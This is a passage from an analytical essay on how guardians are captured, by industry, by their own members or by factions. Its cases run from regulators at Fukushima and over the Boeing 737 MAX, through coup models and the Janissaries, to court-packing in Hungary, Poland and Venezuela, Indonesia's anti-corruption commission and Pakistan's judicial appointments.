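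Regulators who come from industry can be lenient even when they expect no reward. A 2026 study by Kubic, Silva and Toynbee looked at SEC accountants who review companies' published accounts. According to Texas McCombs' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*, a reviewer who used to work for the accounting firm Deloitte is less likely to find an error in accounts that Deloitte audited, even with no financial stake. The bias fades after several years in government. This is some of the better evidence for Kwak's idea of cultural capture, though deHaan and colleagues found no such difference among SEC lawyers from private firms.

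Hiring a former official can also benefit a firm for reasons that have little to do with leniency. Emery and Faccio (2025) found in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* that firms were more likely to win government contracts after appointing someone who had left a regulator within the past two years. They attribute this to the recruit's knowledge.

All these studies depend on large numbers of similar decisions. A patent office makes hundreds of thousands of them, so a small bias shows up in the averages. A regulator that guards against rare disasters may make only one bad decision that matters. The evidence then has to come from official inquiries, which can question witnesses and read internal documents but cannot test whether an honest official would have decided differently.

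### Fukushima

TEPCO held the most important information about the risk at Fukushima Daiichi. In 2002 a government panel warned that an earthquake capable of causing a large tsunami could strike anywhere along the ocean trench off Japan's north-east coast. TEPCO's engineers applied the warning to the plant in 2008 and calculated a wave of up to 15.7 metres. The reactors stood on ground about 10 metres above the sea. TEPCO's executives asked a civil engineering society to study the method further, and built no new defences while they waited. The company gave NISA, the regulator, the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

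NISA had reason to act even without that figure, because it had known for years that a wave reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. The Diet's commission found that the regulators had been lenient about this danger. Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, which set safety guidelines, told operators they need not plan for a long blackout, then asked them to write the justification. NISA also failed to pass on measures for keeping reactors cool when much of a plant was out of action, which American regulators had ordered after the attacks of September 2001. The Diet's commission thought those measures might have prevented the accident.

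Some of this may have been honest error. Japan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the state was not liable to residents who had fled, because the real tsunami was larger than the one TEPCO had calculated and came from a different direction, so a sea wall built to the 2008 estimate would probably not have stopped it. That reasoning is fair for the wall, but it doesn't cover cheaper precautions such as watertight rooms for the generators. Uncertainty about the height of a wave also doesn't justify letting the operators write their own exemption.

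Lack of expertise explains more. The Diet's commission said that it had led to capture. Japanese officials are typically generalists, according to Incerti (2025) in *How firms, bureaucrats, and ministries benefit from the revolving door*. Generalists had to take TEPCO's calculations largely on trust. Incerti also found that Japanese firms received more government loans after hiring senior officials from the elite economic ministries. Those loans went to other firms, so they are not evidence for critics' long-held suspicion that retirement jobs at the utilities softened NISA's regulation of nuclear power.

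A shortage of experts can explain why NISA relied on the company's figures, but not why it failed to insist on reinforcement that it knew was necessary. That failure and the blackout exemption are the main evidence for capture.

Japan abolished NISA in 2012 and gave its work to a new Nuclear Regulation Authority, outside the ministry that promotes nuclear power. The law limits the return of the authority's staff to ministries that promote nuclear power. New standards in 2013 applied to existing reactors as well as new ones. In 2024 the authority refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart, its first refusal under those standards. It has also approved restarts, including one at TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in January 2026.

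That same month, the authority halted its review of the Hamaoka plant after the owner, Chubu Electric, admitted that it might have manipulated earthquake data. A whistleblower had tipped the authority off. The new regulator acted far more firmly than NISA had, but it still depended on the operator for data and on an insider to learn of the problem.

### The 737 MAX

Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

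The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, had delegated much of the work to Boeing's own employees. These employees act as the FAA's representatives while Boeing pays their salaries. In Laffont and Tirole's terms, the transfer cost of a favour is close to zero, because the firm can reward silence through the ordinary payroll. (Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid their own pollution auditors in much the same way, until an experiment changed the arrangement for some of them.)

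The transport committee of the US House of Representatives reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but none of them told the FAA. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and enabled it to move the tail surface about four times as far. The FAA officials who decided on pilot training did not learn of the change in time. They agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual and did not require simulator training.

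Boeing had a large financial stake in that decision, since it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. One of the two was the only person prosecutors charged, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

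A regulator that has been lied to is deceived rather than captured, because it would have acted differently if it had known the truth. The training decision was probably a case of deception. Other parts of the record look more like capture. FAA engineers wanted Boeing to better protect the MAX's rudder cables from engine debris, but FAA managers overruled them after Boeing objected. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The agency reminded pilots of an emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

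That last decision may have been an honest misjudgement, because the FAA shared Boeing's belief that pilots would recognise the fault within seconds, though this belief was harder to defend after the first crash in October 2018. The FAA also had only a few dozen staff to oversee about 1,500 Boeing employees working on its behalf, so it could not have done the certification itself. But the shortage was partly a result of policy. Congress had encouraged delegation for years, and weeks before the first crash it passed a law, with the industry's support, that pushed the FAA to delegate more. Like the Minerals Management Service, the FAA was largely doing what legislators wanted, so if this was capture, some of it happened in Congress.

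Congress reversed course in December 2020 with a law that requires manufacturers to disclose details of safety-critical systems, gives the FAA a say over which of their employees may represent it, and penalises managers who interfere with those employees. The FAA had already taken back the final inspection of each new MAX from Boeing in 2019. In 2024, an expert panel created by the law reported that Boeing had made it harder to retaliate against employees who represent the FAA, but that retaliation was still possible, particularly through decisions about their pay. The FAA still renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years in 2025. That September, the FAA and Boeing began doing the final inspections in alternate weeks.

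## How guardians come to serve themselves

A guardian can neglect its duty even when no firm is offering it jobs or friendship, because its own members want money, security and power. Ethics laws that make it harder for firms to reward officials do little to prevent this insider capture. It is most obvious in armed guardians, because they can take what they want by force.

### What a loyal guard costs

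A palace guard strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to replace him. Suppose the guard can either stay loyal and collect its pay every year, or try to seize power, which brings a prize if the attempt succeeds and nothing if it fails. The guard values a payment next year at only a fraction *d* of the same payment now, so pay that continues for ever is worth pay/(1 − *d*) today. The guard stays loyal if

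pay/(1 − *d*) ≥ chance of success × prize.

Some invented numbers illustrate the condition. If *d* is 0.95, the prize is worth 100 and an attempt has a 30% chance of success, the ruler has to pay at least 1.5 a year. If he gives the guard better weapons and its chance rises to 60%, he has to pay 3. He also has to pay an impatient guard more. If *d* is 0.8, he has to pay 6 even when the chance of success is 30%.

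The guard must also believe that the pay will continue. If it sees a 10% chance each year that the ruler will disband it without compensation, the required pay at a 30% chance of success rises from 1.5 to 4.35. *Quis custodiet ipsos custodes* (Besley and Robinson, 2010) presents a model built around the ruler's promises. According to the summary in *Regime Spoiler or Regime Pawn* (Amegashie, 2014), a ruler who can commit to future pay offers soldiers an "efficiency wage", high enough that they would be sorry to lose it. Otherwise, he keeps the army small to prevent a coup and accepts weaker protection.

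McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, doubt that a dictator would have much trouble finding money for his soldiers. They also object that no coup happens in Besley and Robinson's model, although coups caused more than two-thirds of the irregular changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002. That is a real gap, but the threat of a coup can explain why an army is small even if no coup happens, much as the threat of bribery explains the legislature's clumsy rules in Laffont and Tirole's model, where nobody pays a bribe.

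### When a usurper inherits the enemy

Scholars had usually assumed that outside threats make coups more likely, because a ruler facing a dangerous enemy has to build a stronger army. McMahon and Slantchev point out that whoever takes power in a coup still faces that enemy. After soldiers overthrew Mali's president in March 2012, during a Tuareg rebellion, the new rulers had to fight the rebels too.

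In McMahon and Slantchev's model, each side's chance of winning a fight is its share of the combined strength. Suppose the ruler's own defences have a strength of 1 and a general's army has a strength of 4. A coup then has an 80% chance of success. Personal rule is worth 1 to the general, and his present position is worth 0.25. He loses 0.30 by attempting a coup, whether or not it succeeds. (McMahon and Slantchev use 0.25 and 0.30 for these values in their plots.) Whoever is in charge afterwards must defeat the outside enemy or lose everything.

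| Strength of the enemy | General's chance of defeating it | Value of staying loyal | Value of attempting a coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 | 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.30 = 0.34 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 | 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.30 = 0.10 |

The general turns on the ruler if the enemy is weak enough and otherwise stays loyal. With these numbers, the threshold is an enemy strength of about 3.3.

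A stronger enemy deters a general from staging a coup only if the coup itself would cause him large losses. The enemy's strength reduces the value of ruling and the value of loyal service in the same proportion, but it doesn't reduce those losses.

To keep the army loyal, the enemy must also be as dangerous to the general as to the ruler. Paine argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (2022) that the general is often in less danger, because a competent army can stand aside during an uprising and go on to serve the next government. Egypt's army did roughly this in 2011, when it declined to fight the crowds demanding that President Hosni Mubarak leave. Paine concludes that an outside threat secures a competent army's loyalty only when it comes from a radical movement that endangers everyone at the top of the regime.

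The ruler also has to know how strong the enemy is. If he knows its strength is 1, he can prevent a coup by limiting the general's strength to about 2.2, which still gives a 69% chance of victory. But often only the general knows the enemy's strength. A ruler who wrongly expects a weak enemy then sends an army of strength 2.2 against an enemy of strength 4, and its chance of winning is 35% instead of 50%. A ruler who wrongly expects a strong enemy makes the general strong enough to overthrow him and gives him no reason not to. McMahon and Slantchev therefore blame coups on uncertainty about threats rather than on the threats themselves.

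Studies have found fewer coups during wars and crises, which fits the model, but soldiers at the front also have less opportunity to plot. The model treats an army as a single general, whereas real plotters have to recruit others without being betrayed. Its point about information seems stronger than the rest, and it also applies to unarmed guardians. A guardian usually knows more than its principal about the danger it guards against, so one that wants a larger budget or wider powers has a reason to exaggerate the danger.

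Rulers can secure loyalty more easily by choosing officers who already benefit from the existing order. Under apartheid, South Africa allowed only white soldiers to fight. In the model, this raises the value of the general's present position, so he is easier to keep loyal. But these officers are loyal to their own group's privileges, so they could not be relied on to uphold a safeguard that threatened those privileges.

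### The Janissaries

Guards can profit from their position without ruling. Rome's Praetorian Guard, which protected the emperor, murdered Pertinax in 193 and sold the throne to the senator Didius Julianus for a promised 25,000 sesterces per man. Julianus ruled for about nine weeks before the frontier general Septimius Severus marched on Rome, took the throne and disbanded the guard.

The Janissaries, the Ottoman sultans' standing infantry, took much longer to become a danger to the men they served. The sultans created the corps in the fourteenth century and filled it mainly with boys whom officials took from Christian families, converted to Islam and trained for years. İstanbul Tarihi's *The Place of Soldiers in the Social Life of Istanbul* notes that Janissaries could not marry or run businesses. According to Foreign Exchanges' *Today in Middle Eastern history*, the economic limits on them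 kept them from building independent power as a hereditary military class. Plato hoped for something similar from guardians who owned no land or gold.

The restrictions broke down during the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. TheCollector's *How the Janissaries Became the Most Powerful Force in Ottoman History* describes how sultans came to let Janissaries marry. The soldiers' sons then began to join the corps. Foreign Exchanges explains that the Janissaries went into business because they realised that no other authority in the empire could make them obey the rules.

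Yılmaz (2011), in *The Economic and Social Roles of Janissaries*, gives a more sympathetic explanation, drawing on court, salary and conscription records from Istanbul. Firearms had made large armies with short training more useful than small ones with long training, so the government started admitting Muslim subjects to the corps, which grew from about 13,000 men in the mid-sixteenth century to between 35,000 and 40,000 in the early seventeenth. Costly wars then strained the treasury, and from 1585 the government repeatedly reduced the silver in its coins. Soldiers whose pay no longer covered their needs took up trades. Some remained poor and lived in slum-like barracks, while the richest were more moneylenders or merchants than soldiers.

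Official histories of the period blamed the corps' corruption for the empire's decline, but Yılmaz's evidence suggests the government did much of the damage itself. The two explanations can both be true if they apply to different stages. The government first broke its side of the bargain, and by the time it might have wanted to restore the old rules, the corps was too strong to accept them.

In terms of the loyalty condition, the Janissaries' real pay fell while their numbers rose, which improved their chance of success. They never tried to rule the empire themselves, but they could replace one member of the dynasty with another, and a new sultan customarily paid them an accession bonus. In 1622 they deposed Osman II, whom they suspected of planning to replace them with a new army, and he was dead within days. In 1703 they helped remove Mustafa II.

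Selim III built a new army with European training. The reference publisher EBSCO recounts that in 1807 the Janissaries and their allies in the city rebelled against it and higher taxes, and Selim lost his throne and then his life. His new troops threatened the Janissaries' own jobs, whereas Russia, with which the empire was at war, mostly threatened the sultan's provinces. This may be why the Janissaries rebelled during a war, when McMahon and Slantchev's argument might lead one to expect loyalty.

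The case for calling this insider capture is good but incomplete. Yılmaz found that Janissaries and artisans had grown close in seventeenth-century Istanbul and protested together, so the corps also gave ordinary townspeople a way to resist a sultan. Someone who thinks sultans needed restraining could see the Janissaries as a rough guardian of the city. But their job was to defend the empire, and they repeatedly blocked reforms that would have helped it defend itself.

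Mahmud II took the throne in 1808 and waited eighteen years before moving against the Janissaries. By then the rolls listed some 135,000 of them, many of whom drew pay without serving as soldiers. When the corps revolted against another military reform in June 1826, his artillery shelled its barracks, and his government killed thousands of its members and abolished it. This was more than two centuries after Osman II was suspected of wanting to replace the corps. Mahmud could abolish it only because he had other troops who would obey him.

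### Officials who cannot be replaced

An unarmed agency can also become very hard to remove. Robert Michels, a German-born sociologist, explained how in his 1911 book *Political Parties*. He studied socialist parties and trade unions, especially in Germany, because they were more committed to equality than other organisations. He reasoned that if a few officials came to dominate even these, the cause must be organisation itself.

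Michels argues that ten thousand members cannot negotiate with an employer or manage a strike fund together, so they choose delegates, who become full-time officials as the work gets more complicated. These officials learn the law, the accounts and the rules of debate. They also edit the party newspaper and prepare the agenda for party congresses, so members learn how their leaders are performing mainly from the leaders themselves. Most members are busy and stay away from meetings. If a congress opposes the leaders, they can threaten to resign, and the members usually back down because nobody else knows how to do the job.

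The officials meanwhile acquire interests of their own. A former factory worker who has spent ten years in a party office doesn't want to go back to the factory. He depends on the organisation for his income and standing, so he becomes wary of anything that might endanger it, including the struggle it exists to pursue. He may sincerely believe that what is good for the organisation is good for the cause. The chairman of the Fukushima commission complained of much the same belief among Japanese officials. Michels called this tendency the "iron law of oligarchy".

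The "iron law of oligarchy", which holds that organisations inevitably come to be ruled by a few, has exceptions. *Union Democracy* (1956), by the sociologists Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, describes one such exception, the International Typographical Union, which represented printers in North America. Two organised parties had competed to run the union for decades, and members regularly voted the incumbents out. Printers spent much of their free time together in clubs that the union's leaders did not control, so an opposition could find supporters and spread its own account of events. Printing was also well paid and respected, so a defeated president could return to his trade without losing much and had less reason to cling to office.

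Lipset and his colleagues thought such conditions rare, so the printers' case disproves the iron law but doesn't show that most organisations escape it. The case does suggest that, to escape the iron law, a guardian would need people outside its leadership who have their own information, and a rival team that could take over. A legislature that oversees an inspectorate often has neither. It judges the inspectors mainly by the reports they write, and if it dismissed them all, it would have nobody ready to inspect the reactors.

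Long terms and protection from dismissal can make this worse, because they also protect an inspector who has come to defend the agency. Short terms would bring in new people more often, but they would also reduce expertise and send more officials through the revolving door.

### The atomic priesthood

Michels saw officials' control over information as an unwanted by-product of organisation. Thomas Sebeok, an American scholar of signs and communication, proposed creating such control on purpose. In the early 1980s the engineering company Bechtel hired him to advise a task force that wanted to stop people from digging into a nuclear waste repository for 10,000 years, or about 300 generations, after it closed.

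Sebeok (1982), in *Pandora's Box*, argued that no single message could last that long. English speakers today cannot read Old English without training, and people far in the future might misunderstand pictures too. He recommended a relay, in which the first warnings at the site would address only the next three generations, in plain English and familiar symbols. They would also include a request to rewrite them in about 250 years, in whatever form worked best by then, and to pass on the same request.

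Sebeok saw that later generations might ignore the request, so he proposed an "atomic priesthood" to enforce it. This committee of physicists, radiation doctors, linguists, anthropologists and other experts would be independent of government and choose its own new members. Everyone else would learn a legend, renewed by a yearly ritual, so that superstition kept them away from the site. Sebeok called the legend a "false trail", and only the committee would know the truth. The committee could enforce the request by whatever means it had, perhaps including a veiled threat of supernatural punishment. Progressive Geographies' *Thomas Sebeok, Umberto Eco and the Semiotics of Nuclear Waste* (2025) describes a short report he wrote on the subject for the US government's waste programme in 1984.

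Critics object that the plan would create a privileged caste and deceive everyone else. Sebeok partly anticipated this by calling "priesthood" merely a colourful name for a self-perpetuating committee. But a committee that alone knows the truth, selects its own successors and can frighten the public would have nearly every advantage that Michels described, and would not have to face an electorate. Its members could exploit the legend by extending the forbidden area to land they wanted or demanding gifts for performing the ritual, and nobody outside could tell that they had strayed from their task. They would also have no reason to admit it if the site became safe.

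The plan might also fail. Folklore specialists told Sebeok they knew of no precedent for deliberately starting such a tradition. The nearest parallel they could think of was the curses on Egyptian royal tombs, which had not kept robbers out.

The relay doesn't need a secret. Sebeok also wanted archives of accurate scientific information that later generations would update. A committee that looked after public archives would be much less dangerous, since any physicist could check its claims. But open archives cannot warn people who no longer understand radiation. The legend is meant for those people, who are also the least able to tell whether the priests are still guarding the waste or only their own position.

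## How a faction takes over a court or watchdog

A party that wins an election can usually change the law, but a constitutional court may strike the change down, and an anti-corruption agency may arrest the party's treasurer. Factional capture removes these checks by giving the party control of the guardian, which then approves what the party does and acts against its rivals. Courts are the best-documented cases because judges work in public and give written reasons, so outsiders can follow the capture step by step.

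### The usual steps

In *Abusive Judicial Review*, Landau and Dixon (2020) sort most legal methods of taking over a court into packing, which changes who sits on it, and curbing, which changes what it can do.

The simplest way to pack a court is to wait for vacancies and fill them with loyalists. A party that wants control sooner can add seats, lower the retirement age to force out older judges, or impeach judges who rule against it. Bolivia's legislature began impeaching three constitutional judges in 2014 after they ruled against the government, and all three eventually lost their posts. A government can also use promotions to warn judges against opposing it. India's Supreme Court held in 1973 that Indira Gandhi's government could not amend the constitution to put certain matters beyond the reach of judges. The next day, Gandhi passed over three senior judges from the majority and made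 a dissenter chief justice, breaking the custom of appointing the most senior judge.

A government that wants to curb a court can cut its budget, take away its power over certain kinds of case, or change its procedure. It can also manipulate who hears a particular case. When Nicaragua's Supreme Court considered in 2009 whether President Daniel Ortega could run again, his allies avoided notifying the opposition judges and seated friendly substitutes, so the ruling in his favour was unanimous. If these methods fail, the government can refuse to publish or obey the rulings. Bribes and threats also work, and are harder to prove. Judges who have seen what happened to a colleague may give in before anyone threatens them.

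Most of these steps look ordinary on their own, and democracies have changed a court's size or retirement age for good reasons. But the captor's intent, which is hard to establish when an industry captures its regulator, is often easier to show here, because a party capturing a court has to pass many of its measures in public and their timing can reveal its motive.

### Hungary

The Fidesz party won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in April 2010, enough to amend the constitution without other parties' votes. It began by giving itself a majority on the committee that nominated constitutional judges. Until then, each party had equal representation on the committee, so the opposition had a say in nominations.

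When Hungary's Constitutional Court struck down a retroactive 98% tax on severance payments, parliament took away most of the court's power to review fiscal laws. It then enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15 and lengthened their terms from nine years to twelve. The court still held that it could review fiscal laws on some grounds, and in January 2013 it struck down a voter-registration law that Fidesz wanted. That March, a constitutional amendment cancelled the force of the court's older rulings. By then Fidesz had chosen close to a majority of the judges.

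Parliament had also lowered the retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62. Both the Constitutional Court and the European Court of Justice ruled against this in 2012, but by then other people had filled many of the posts, and most of the retired judges did not return to their old positions. Poland tried the same thing with its Supreme Court in 2018. The outcome was different largely because the European court acted faster. It ordered an immediate halt while it considered the case, and the judges went back to work.

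### Poland

Poland's Law and Justice party (PiS) won the October 2015 election without enough seats to amend the constitution. Landau and Dixon think this made the Constitutional Tribunal more valuable to the party, because only a friendly tribunal would uphold laws that the constitution seemed to forbid.

The party's opponents gave it an opportunity shortly before the election, when the outgoing parliament elected five judges, two of them to seats that would not fall vacant until after the new parliament had met. President Andrzej Duda, an ally of PiS, refused to swear in any of the five, and the new parliament elected five judges of its own. The tribunal ruled that three of the original five had a right to their seats, but Duda still did not swear them in.

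Parliament next changed the tribunal's procedure. A law of December 2015 required 13 of the 15 judges to sit in most cases and two-thirds of them to agree before they could strike anything down. They also had to take cases in order of arrival, so a challenge to a new law might wait for years. The tribunal struck this law down in March 2016, but the government refused to publish the ruling. That December the term of the tribunal's president ended, and Duda appointed a successor whom PiS had put on the bench. The government challenged the right of some of the remaining independent judges to sit, and others had to take leave. The government then brought the dispute over the three seats back to the tribunal. Two of the judges whose appointments were in doubt sat on the bench that heard it, and the bench reinterpreted the earlier ruling in the government's favour.

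A year later, PiS extended its control to the courts below by letting parliament choose most members of the National Council of the Judiciary, which nominates judges throughout the country. Until then, judges had elected those members.

### Venezuela

Venezuela's 1999 constitution, sponsored by President Hugo Chávez, gave the judges of its new Supreme Tribunal of Justice strong protection on paper. According to Human Rights Watch, the legislature needed a two-thirds vote to impeach one. Many of the first judges were loyal to Luis Miquelena, then Chávez's right-hand man. Caracas Chronicles' *How Independent is Venezuela's Supreme Tribunal of Justice?* (2024) recounts that they broke with Chávez when Miquelena did in 2002. That August, the tribunal refused to put four officers on trial over the coup that had briefly removed Chávez in April.

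In May 2004, Chávez's supporters in the National Assembly passed a law that raised the number of judges on Venezuela's Supreme Tribunal from 20 to 32. The law also let the Assembly annul a judge's appointment without the two-thirds vote required to remove a judge. The tribunal's vice-president was among those who lost their seats. In December the Assembly named 17 new judges, a majority of the enlarged tribunal.

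Garoupa, Rosales and Spruk (2025) study an earlier stage, when an emergency committee overhauled the Venezuelan judiciary in the name of modernising it. They estimate how independent the courts would otherwise have been by comparing Venezuela with countries that made no radical constitutional change. They treat the overhaul as an assault that undermined judicial independence, so the packing of 2004 probably completed a capture that was already under way.

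### What 45,474 rulings show

Caracas Chronicles' *What's the 45,475th stripe to a tiger* (2015) gave a widely repeated statistic about the packed tribunal, that the government had lost "not a single case out of 45,474" since 2004.

Three chambers of Venezuela's supreme tribunal issued 45,474 decisions between 2005 and 2013, but that total includes every procedural order and is not a count of cases the government won. It comes from a study by four Venezuelan lawyers, which Caracas Chronicles' *Red justice in numbers* (2014) reported as proof that the tribunal had never ruled against the government. The association of lawyers and law professors that published the study, Un Estado de Derecho, summarised it for the United Nations in its *Informe alternativo al cuarto informe periódico de la República Bolivariana de Venezuela* (2015). The Constitutional Chamber issued 20,798 of the decisions,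 the Political-Administrative Chamber 22,813 and the Electoral Chamber 1,863. Only 9% of the Constitutional Chamber's decisions concerned direct challenges to public authorities, and only 8% of the Political-Administrative Chamber's settled the merits of a case.

The government's record looks different when the procedural orders are left out:

| Type of case, 2005–2013 | Decided | Applicant won at least in part |
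|---|---|---|
| Suits to annul an administrative act | 1,197 | 118 (10%) |
| Suits for money from public bodies | 363 | 89 (25%) |
| Private requests for urgent orders against public bodies | 966 | 17 (2%) |
| Public bodies' requests for urgent orders against private parties | 100 | 99 (99%) |
| Challenges over elections to public office | 50 | 12 (24%) |

Public bodies lost more than 200 times in the first two rows alone. The Constitutional Chamber even upheld challenges to two of the president's decrees, on ports and on the state's legal office. But the winners were mostly workers, pensioners, charities and small firms, and no award exceeded $200,000. The Political-Administrative Chamber never ruled against an expropriation, a price control or anything else on which a senior official had taken a public position. The Constitutional Chamber never found that the president had violated anyone's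 constitutional rights. Nine of the twelve successful election challenges clearly favored either the government's side or the opposition, and eight of those nine favored the government's side.

Un Estado de Derecho was openly hostile to the government, and its summary does not compare the results with the years before 2004 or with other countries, where suits against the state also often fail. Public bodies may have asked for urgent orders only when they had a strong case, which could explain some of the gap between 99% and 2%, but hardly all of it. The study supports the claim that the government lost small cases and never one that mattered to it, which is narrower than the famous claim.

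### What a captured court adds

Capturing a court is more useful to a ruler than closing it, because other people go on treating its rulings as law. Landau and Dixon call it "abusive judicial review" when judges interpret a constitution in a way that intentionally attacks the minimum core of electoral democracy. In the weak form, judges uphold what the regime has already done, while in the strong form they undermine democracy themselves, for instance by banning opposition parties.

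A regime that has captured a court benefits from the respect that courts have mostly earned elsewhere. Opposition politicians often accept rulings they dislike. Foreign governments that would condemn a president for shutting down a parliament are slower to condemn a court, and treaties that threaten sanctions for breaking the constitutional order have mainly been used against coups. A court can also do what the regime cannot or dare not do itself. Presidents in Bolivia, Honduras and Nicaragua either lacked the votes to amend their constitutions or feared the consequences, so judges removed presidential term limits for them by ruling that part of the constitution was itself unconstitutional.

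Venezuela is an extreme case of court capture. After the opposition won the legislature by a wide margin in December 2015, the country's supreme tribunal blocked the legislature in repeated rulings, and in March 2017 it announced that it would take over the legislature's functions. It withdrew the most sweeping parts within days, but the Organization of American States still declared the rulings "an alteration of the constitutional order" (International Commission of Jurists, 2017).

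By then the tribunal had little credibility left, at least abroad. When President Nicolás Maduro asked it to confirm that he had won the election of July 2024, the opposition had already published records from 80% of the voting booths showing that he had lost badly. ABC News' *Venezuela's Supreme Court certifies Maduro's claims that he won presidential election* reports that the tribunal called the records forgeries. Few governments other than Maduro's allies were persuaded, but the ruling still gave Venezuelan officials and soldiers a legal reason to keep obeying him. In January 2026, hours after American forces seized Maduro, the tribunal gave them a similar reason to obey his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, by ordering her to take over.

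The government's minor losses in the table may help with this. A court that sometimes rules for a pensioner looks more like a real court, and the government gives up very little.

A weakness of Landau and Dixon's definition is that it relies on intent. Judges may uphold a power grab out of fear, or because they honestly read the constitution that way, and outsiders can seldom tell which. Tushnet (2021), reviewing a later book by the pair, finds their arguments thought-provoking but sometimes "mistaken or overstated". Their explanation of why regimes want courts does not depend on intent, since a ruling lends legality to the regime whatever the judge's motive.

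### Indonesia's anti-corruption commission

The same methods work on watchdogs. Indonesia's Corruption Eradication Commission (KPK) started work in 2003 with the power to tap phones and prosecute its own cases, and it answered to no ministry. Its prosecutions put a speaker of parliament and a chief justice of the Constitutional Court in prison.

In September 2019, Indonesia's parliament rushed through a law that brought the anti-corruption commission, the KPK, into the executive branch and made its staff civil servants. Investigators now needed a supervisory board's permission to tap phones, conduct searches or seize evidence, and the president chose the board's first members. Parliament also picked a police general, Firli Bahuri, to chair the commission, although KPK officials had accused him of a serious ethics breach. Students held some of the largest protests in twenty years.

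The law had respectable arguments behind it. Civil libertarians dislike phone taps that no outsider has approved. The new law let the KPK drop an investigation after naming a suspect. Previously it could not, which was hard on the innocent. But the staffing rule gave the commission's leaders a way to get rid of staff. In 2021 they made employees take a test of national loyalty to become civil servants. Of about 1,350 who took it, 75 failed, and more than 50 lost their jobs, including Novel Baswedan, the KPK's best-known investigator.

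The KPK kept working and arrested two cabinet ministers in late 2020. In 2021 the Constitutional Court removed the need for the board's permission but left most of the law in place. Police later named Firli as a suspect in the extortion of a minister the KPK was investigating. He denied the allegation and resigned in December 2023.

This case is closer to industry capture than to factional capture, because nearly every party supported the law and legislators were among the people the KPK existed to restrain. Unlike an ordinary industry, however, legislators could write the regulator's statute themselves. The capture was also only partial, since the agency still arrested two ministers.

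### Pakistan's change of appointments

None of these cases shows how the same court would have behaved if someone else had picked its judges. Pakistan comes closer to an experiment, because it changed who picked the judges of its provincial high courts. Until 2010 the president had wide discretion over these appointments. A constitutional amendment then gave the choice to a judicial commission, on which senior judges had the most influence.

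The economist Sultan Mehmood studied the effect of the 2010 reform in *The Impact of Presidential Appointment of Judges* (2022). He used the rule that high court judges retire at 62 to separate the reform's effect from that of other changes in Pakistan, including the departure of a military ruler in 2008. The commission soon filled many seats in courts where many judges were near that age in 2010, while the president's choices stayed for years in courts with younger judges. Nobody had arranged the judges' ages with the reform in mind, so a later difference between those courts probably comes from who appointed the judges.

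Judges chosen by the commission ruled for the government less often than those chosen by the president. The difference mattered most in disputes over land, which Pakistani governments often take from private owners. Mehmood estimates that presidential appointment had led to extra expropriations worth about 0.14% of national income a year. Patronage probably explains the difference in rulings, since presidents had tended to choose lawyers who were already active in politics.

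Fewer government victories in court do not necessarily mean better justice, and judges on a commission could favour their own friends, a form of insider capture. Politicians can also target the commission itself. In October 2024 a further amendment gave politicians a much larger share of the seats on Pakistan's commission. Another amendment, in November 2025, moved constitutional cases from the Supreme Court to a new court. The president appointed the new court's first judges on the prime minister's advice.

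### Why insulation cuts both ways

The usual defence against factional capture is insulation through long terms, limits on dismissal and other rules that shield a guardian from pressure. These rules protect whoever holds the seat. If a court has 15 judges with staggered nine-year terms, five seats fall vacant every three years, and a hostile government that obeys the rules will need almost five years to appoint a majority. But if a faction has already filled the court, an honest successor will need just as long to repair it. With twelve-year terms, like those Hungary adopted, both will need more than six years.

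Insulation can hold back the people repairing a court for longer than it held back the faction that captured it, because the faction may be willing to cheat. PiS and Chávez's supporters did not wait for vacancies, whereas reformers who want to restore the rule of law are reluctant to break the law to do so.

After PiS lost its majority in October 2023, Donald Tusk's coalition inherited a Constitutional Tribunal on which PiS's parliament had elected every judge. In March 2024 parliament declared that some of them held their seats unlawfully, and the government stopped publishing the tribunal's rulings, as PiS had been condemned for doing in 2016. The coalition had a better excuse, because the European Court of Human Rights had held in 2021 that a bench including one of the disputed judges was not a lawful tribunal. Still, the government took over part of the court's job by deciding for itself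 which rulings count.

New legislation would be cleaner, but the coalition lacks the votes to override a presidential veto. Duda sent the coalition's main reforms to the tribunal they were meant to change. His PiS-backed successor, Karol Nawrocki, has been no more helpful since taking office in August 2025. In March 2026 parliament elected six judges to vacant seats on the tribunal, but Nawrocki swore in only two. The other four took their oaths in parliament, so Poland again had a dispute over judges whom a president would not swear in.

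The lower courts are even harder to repair. More than 2,000 judges were appointed or promoted through the council that PiS remade, and most of them have spent their time on divorces, debts and burglaries. Cancelling all the appointments would cast doubt on their rulings in those cases. The Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, warned in 2024 against removing such judges without considering their individual circumstances.

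In April 2026 Péter Magyar's Tisza party ended sixteen years of Fidesz rule in Hungary and won more than two-thirds of the seats. Magyar called on the president and the heads of the main judicial bodies to resign. One of them, the Constitutional Court's president Péter Polt, had been chief prosecutor for most of the Fidesz years, and the old parliament had elected him in 2025 to a twelve-year term. Tisza doesn't have to wait for such terms to end, because it can amend the constitution alone. That makes repair possible, but Fidesz also acted lawfully when it used a two-thirds majority to remake the court, so lawfulness alone doesn't distinguish repair from capture. A better sign of repair would be new rules that also constrain Tisza, such as requiring the opposition to agree to each new judge, although this would let Fidesz block appointments indefinitely.

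### Slaughter and Cook

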